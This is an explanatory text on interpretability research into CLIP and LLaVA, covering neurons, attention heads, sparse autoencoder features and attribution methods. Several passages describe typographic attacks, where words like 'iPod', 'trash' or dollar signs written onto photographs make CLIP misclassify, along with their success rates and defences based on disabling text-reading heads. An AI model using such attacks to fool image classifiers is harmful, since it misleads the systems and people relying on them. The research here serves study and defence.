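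In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) connected such mistakes to single neurons in a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network. They concentrated on its final convolutional layer. For each neuron, they collected the photographs that activated it most, generated artificial images that activated it strongly, and tested its response to pictures of English words. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider".

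Goh and colleagues inspected a sample of 50 neurons and judged 76 per cent of them interpretable. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. The sample is small, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points, and they made the judgements themselves.

LIME or SHAP could explain CLIP's score for "iPod" using the apple and the note as components. Hiding the note would presumably lower the score sharply, while hiding the apple would lower it only slightly or even raise it. The left column of answers below is therefore an inference from the attack, not a published result.

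| Question | Region attribution (inferred) | Neuron study |
|---|---|---|
| What in the picture led to "iPod"? | The note | Probably neurons that respond to things and to their written names |
| Does the word matter, or only the paper? | Unclear without another query, using a blank note | The word, since such neurons respond to text alone |
| Which other words would cause mistakes? | No answer | "Trash", "meow" and dollar signs, among others |

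The last row gives the best reason to look inside the model. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "$$$", and that the researchers used this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. They could not have got the idea for that test from an explanation of how CLIP classifies an ordinary photograph of a dog.

Goh and colleagues then wrote short texts at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels. "Trash" led CLIP to choose "waste container" for 95.4 per cent of the photographs. "Meow" led it to choose "Siamese cat" for 46.5 per cent, and dollar signs led it to choose "piggy bank" for 36.4 per cent. They had found all three texts by looking at CLIP's neurons.

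However, they found the "iPod" attack by trying ImageNet class names one by one, which requires only the model's outputs. Anyone who suspects that CLIP reads text in images can easily test this without looking inside the model. FIxLIP's link between "doll" in a caption and the printed word "dollar" could have raised the same suspicion. The neurons were more useful for finding texts such as "meow", which is not a class name.

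A neuron can respond to a concept without affecting the model's output. Goh and colleagues tested whether neurons linked to emotion words affect CLIP's output by raising the activation of the neuron most strongly linked to each word while CLIP processed a blank picture. CLIP's score for the word rose, so these neurons influenced the output, at least at the activation levels tested.

### How written words reach CLIP's output

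Newer versions of CLIP mostly use Vision Transformers, which collect information about the whole picture in an extra token, the class token, whose final embedding becomes the image vector. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how written words get into this token. They wrote the name of a wrong class on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and trained two linear classifiers on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word.

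Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose steeply in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the classifier identified the written word with more than 99 per cent accuracy in all the models tested, from the small ViT-B to the very large ViT-bigG.

The class token can therefore contain information about both the apple and the note. CLIP has to choose one label from a list, so the answer "iPod" does not show that it failed to detect the apple. The answer might well be different if the list included "an apple with a note saying iPod".

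Next, Hufe and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention layer contains several heads, which each mix information from the tokens in their own way. On 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom, the researchers measured

text score of a head = attention from the class token to text patches / attention from the class token to all patches

Most attention heads showed no preference for the area with text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. Information about the word rose steeply only after the layers that contained these heads.

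High attention and accurate classifiers don't prove that a head affects the output, so the researchers disabled heads one at a time in order of their text score. They kept each change that improved accuracy on the attacked photographs, and stopped when accuracy on ordinary ones had fallen by a percentage point. Disabling at most 10.1 per cent of the heads raised accuracy on the attacked ImageNet photographs by up to 22 points. Accuracy also rose by up to 31 points on attack datasets that weren't used to choose the heads, so the gain was not just a result of the selection.

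In another experiment, Hufe and colleagues left these heads in place and varied how much the class token attended to itself instead of to the patches. The attacks succeeded less often as it attended more to itself. (One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the formula matches the text.) Because the effect is gradual, it is harder to dismiss as damage from switching off part of the network.

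Attention heads can also process grammar that doesn't correspond to anything in the image. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* cites work by Quantmeyer and others identifying heads in CLIP's text encoder that process negation. An attribution for the word "no" in "There are no children" shows that the word matters but not where the network processes it.

### Directions that stand for concepts

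OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP often recognised photographs taken in San Francisco, but they found no single neuron for the city. They suspected that CLIP encodes it as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form.

Sparse autoencoders are a way to find such directions without naming the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector v as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

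a = σ(Wₑᵀ(v − b))

v̂ = W_dᵀ a + b

Here, a lists how active each feature is, W_d holds the direction of each feature, b is an offset that is the same for every input, and v̂ is the reconstruction of v. The function σ sets most entries of a to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to bring v̂ close to v. If we rotated all the activations, an autoencoder with correspondingly rotated directions and the same feature activations would work equally well, so the method doesn't depend on the network's own coordinates.

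In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on a large version of CLIP, with about 20 active features per picture. They scored each neuron and feature by the similarity of the pictures that activate it, giving more weight to those that activate it most. A score near 1 means that the pictures show much the same thing.

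On a score for how focused a set of pictures is on one concept, the best of CLIP's own neurons reached 0.01 in each of the five places tested. The best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 with a dictionary no larger than the original layer, and 1.00 with a dictionary 64 times as large. In a user study with 1,000 questions, people chose which of two sets of pictures was more focused on one concept, and their choices matched the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was close to chance when the two sets had similar scores and rose to 93.5 per cent when the scores were far apart.

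The contrast with 0.01 probably exaggerates how meaningless the original neurons are. Each neuron is somewhat active for almost every picture, so its score is close to the average similarity of unrelated photographs. A feature that is active for only a few near-identical pictures easily gets a high score. The printed formula divides by the number of picture pairs, which would give every rarely active feature a score near zero, so the published scores make sense only if the software divides by the total weight instead.

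With 20 active features, the autoencoder's reconstruction had an R² of 66.8 per cent, so it missed about a third of the variation in the activations. Allowing 50 features raised R² to 74.9 per cent but made the features less focused. The survey lists further problems, including features that split into several or absorb one another, and notes that autoencoders do worse than supervised methods at controlling models.

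The low scores of CLIP's neurons may differ from Goh and colleagues' 76 per cent because the two studies examined different architectures. Evidence from ordinary image classifiers suggests that architecture matters. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto generated an artificial image that activated the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, then checked whether the classifier gave this image the original label. ResNet-50 did so in 92 per cent of cases, but a Vision Transformer did so in only 11 per cent. When they used six autoencoder features instead of neurons, the figures were 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 99 per cent for the Vision Transformer.

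Single neurons therefore seem to be reasonable units for explaining a ResNet but poor ones for a Vision Transformer, where directions work much better. Anyone explaining a model's internals has to choose the units, just as LIME's users choose between superpixels and squares.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) combined the search for features with the search for heads. They object that Hufe and colleagues measured where a head attends but not what it extracts. Their program learns a separate dictionary of features for each head, then compares the pictures that activate each feature. A feature in one head responded to Siamese cats, while a feature in another responded to pictures that had little in common except the words "Tamron" or "Tabor".

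Liu and colleagues also trace features back to patches. Suppose the class token pays attention aⱼ to token j, and gⱼ is how strongly that token's content supports a given feature. More attention to token j would then change the feature's activation at the rate

aⱼ (gⱼ − Σ aₖgₖ)

where the sum runs over all tokens. In an invented example with only two tokens, attention is 0.5 for the note and 0.5 for the apple, and g is 1 for the note and 0 for the apple. The formula gives 0.25 for the note and −0.25 for the apple, so the feature depends on the note. Their text score averages the positive results over patches with text and compares that average with the one for the other patches.

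They then shifted the attention of the heads most specialised for text away from the patches and onto the class token. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of typographic attacks, this improved accuracy by up to 46.9 per cent, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most about 1 per cent. Another version of the method intervenes only when a head's output is unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text. Many heads fell between the two extremes. Liu and colleagues leave these unclassified, which is sensible because a head may do more than one job.

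### Following a photograph through LLaVA

Each patch embedding that LLaVA takes from CLIP's image encoder starts from a known square of the photograph, but more than 20 attention layers then mix information between the embeddings. An attribution map of the photograph therefore applies to LLaVA's tokens only if information about an object, such as a dog, mostly stays in the tokens at that object's position.

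Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, offer evidence that much of it stays. They took the patch embeddings from the last layer of CLIP's image encoder and applied the projection that CLIP normally uses for the class token. They then compared each patch with each word of the caption by cosine similarity, averaging over 25 slightly shifted copies of the image.

On ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with object outlines, the highest point of the resulting map fell inside the named object in 77.5 per cent of cases. The best earlier method reached 57.5 per cent, and a map of raw attention weights reached 12.1 per cent. The embedding at an object's position therefore usually contains information about that object.

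CLIP computes its score from the class token and discards the final patch embeddings, so changing those embeddings would not change the score. Khan and Lee's grid therefore shows what information is present at each position, but not what raised the similarity, and their description of it as a decomposition of CLIP's score is too strong. For example, the words "left" and "right" produced distinct maps, although CLIP is only moderately better than chance at choosing between captions that differ in a spatial relation.

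LLaVA's answer does depend on patch embeddings. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) report that LLaVA's accuracy at identifying objects fell by more than 70 per cent when they removed the tokens at the object's position. They also translated image tokens into the nearest vocabulary words at each layer of the language model, and these words matched what was in the picture more often in deeper layers.

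This is the most direct support for interpreting a region attribution as describing LLaVA's tokens. It applies to naming objects, which is probably the easiest case. The information needed to answer a question about the weather or the mood of a scene may not be contained in any small group of patches.

Inside the language model, information soon moves from the image tokens to other tokens. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) traced this by blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens at different layers of LLaVA-type models. In the lower layers, general information about the whole picture moved into the question tokens. In the middle layers, information about the objects relevant to the question moved into the same tokens. The upper layers then carried the result to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

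A PixelSHAP value for the dog combines the effects of all these steps. If the value is low, the encoder may have failed to represent the dog, the question tokens may not have picked up information about it, or the question may have been answerable without it. The first possibility is realistic. Baniecki and colleagues cite work by Tong and others on "CLIP-blind pairs", images that look clearly different to people but that CLIP encodes as similar. If two images differ only in the direction a dog faces and the encoder produces nearly the same tokens for both, the language model cannot correctly answer a question about that direction, and hiding regions would not show where the information was lost.

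Changing features inside the encoder also changes LLaVA's answers. Pach and colleagues inserted their autoencoder after the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, gave the model a plain white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of a "pencil" feature, the poem first took on attributes of a pencil and finally was only about pencils. When they gave a "knife" feature negative activations, the model first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the strawberries and the cutting board.

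To measure the effect more broadly, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA for a one-word description and compared the word with the pictures that most activated the altered feature. For the white picture, the average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259 when they altered the feature. Random pairs of pictures and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase was about half of that range. They describe it as a relative improvement of about 22 per cent within the range, but the increase is 22 per cent of the starting score, 0.212.

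These experiments are strong evidence that the features can influence answers, but they provide little evidence about position, because the program set the feature to the same value in every image token. Some of the activations may also be far larger than any real photograph would produce.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports a similar link for written words. Intervening on the circuits that read text in the image encoder improved CLIP's classifications and made larger vision-language models more accurate on questions about pictures with misleading text. So LLaVA seems to inherit CLIP's vulnerability to written labels through the encoder.

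### Background patches that hold global information

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that several large Vision Transformers, including an open reproduction of CLIP, produce a small number of patch embeddings with unusually large values. These mostly occur in plain background, such as sky or an empty wall. They contain less information than other patch embeddings about the pixels at their position and more about the picture as a whole.

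Darcet and colleagues concluded that the networks reuse uninformative patches to store intermediate results. When the researchers added a few extra tokens, called registers, that belonged to no patch, the networks used these instead and the background patches were no longer unusual.

This is evidence against a simple match between image position and internal token. Suppose LLaVA's encoder stores a summary of the scene in a token that started as a patch of sky. Hiding the sky's pixels might hardly change the answer, because the encoder could store the summary in another patch's token, but removing the original token after the encoder has run could change the answer a lot. A region attribution would then correctly show that the sky doesn't matter, even though the token at that position does.

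We can hide a dog at the same two stages. Painting over its pixels keeps information about the dog out of the encoder, except for what its outline or surroundings reveal. Removing the dog's tokens after the encoder leaves any information that other tokens have already picked up. If LLaVA stops mentioning the dog in the first case but still mentions it in the second, the encoder has copied that information into other tokens. Neo and colleagues' result suggests that, for ordinary objects, these copies are often not enough for LLaVA to identify the object.

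The two stages also have different removal problems. Dropping or replacing a token avoids the grey patch that an image encoder might react to, but the language model has probably never processed a picture with missing tokens. Methods that look inside the model by disabling attention heads still need a removal rule too, because setting a head's output to zero may create an activation that is unfamiliar to later layers, just as a black square creates an unfamiliar picture.

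### Information the model doesn't use

Findings about a model's internals may not show what the model uses. A linear classifier can find a concept in the activations even if the model never uses it. Input attributions don't have this weakness, because if the output changes when SHAP hides a region, that region had an effect under that removal rule. The added dog detector is an extreme case. A researcher who inspected its activations would find that it detects dogs very well, but its outgoing weights are zero, so it contributes nothing to the output. CLIP's final patch embeddings are a real example of activations that don't affect the model's output.

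The text classifiers of Hufe and colleagues would have had the same weakness without the experiments on attention heads. Even those experiments only measured an average effect. Disabling the heads improved accuracy across thousands of attacked photographs, but this doesn't prove that the same heads caused CLIP's answer for one particular photograph of an apple.

Hiding the note is still the quickest test for a single photograph. It measures the note's effect through all the attention heads, including any that the researchers failed to find. Looking inside the model is more useful for tasks such as making it ignore written words in future pictures, because a region attribution doesn't show which heads to change.

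### Shapley values for neurons and features

The Shapley formula can be applied to neurons, attention heads or autoencoder features as well as parts of the input, with a value function that gives the output when only some of these are active. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) does this for convolutional image networks, using a multi-armed bandit algorithm to find the most important units with fewer queries, as Anchors does to find its rules. Removing only the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3 on ImageNet.

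Yamauchi and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributed to a single prediction using integrated gradients, which raises all the neurons together from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect along the way. In one example, the picture showed a cat on a cushion and the prediction was "cat". An earlier method, which described the features of the whole picture, gave the explanation "cushions", which matched something visible but didn't reflect what counted towards "cat". Their own method focused on the neurons that contributed to the prediction and gave "whisker spots".

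For CLIP's final image vector, autoencoder features make the calculation particularly simple. If the vector is approximately b + Σ aₖdₖ, where dₖ is the direction of feature k, then its dot product with the text vector v is approximately

b · v + Σ aₖ (dₖ · v)

This is already a sum with one term per feature. If we ignore the division by the vectors' lengths, each feature's Shapley value is its own term, and no sampling is needed. For the labelled apple and the caption "iPod", a feature for the written word might contribute a large positive term and a feature for apples a small or negative one. The part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct needs a separate term, which may not be small, given an R² of 66.8 per cent.

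Features in earlier layers interact before they reach the output, and their Shapley values don't show these interactions, just as Shapley values for regions and words don't. The values also depend on the choice of units. In the two-number example, if we remove a coordinate by setting it to zero in both vectors, the Shapley values are 0.6 and 0 before the rotation and −0.1 and 0.7 after it. Region attributions for the photograph would be the same in both cases.

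SHAP can also connect a region of the picture with an internal feature. It can explain any number the model computes, so someone with access to the weights can use the activation of the Spider-Man neuron in place of CLIP's similarity score. The Shapley values then show which regions activate the neuron. Used this way, SHAP is no longer model-agnostic, but the procedure is the same and it still has the usual problems with missing regions.

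It is harder to say how well ordinary input attributions agree with internal measurements. Khan and Lee's tests on MS COCO come fairly close to comparing them. They drew a box around the highlighted area of each map and counted how often this box overlapped enough with the human-drawn one. Their internal map succeeded in 19.1 per cent of cases with 25 runs of the model, while RISE succeeded in 7.3 per cent with 8,001 runs. But the two methods explained different versions of CLIP, and the human-drawn boxes show where the objects are, not what either model used.

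A better test would use SHAP to explain CLIP's score for "iPod" on many objects labelled like the apple, first with the network intact and then with the heads that respond to written text disabled. If the note's attribution fell to nearly zero and the object's changed little, those heads would account for the effect SHAP had assigned to the note. If the note kept a high attribution, either another part of the network also responds to the text, or CLIP was responding to the paper itself.
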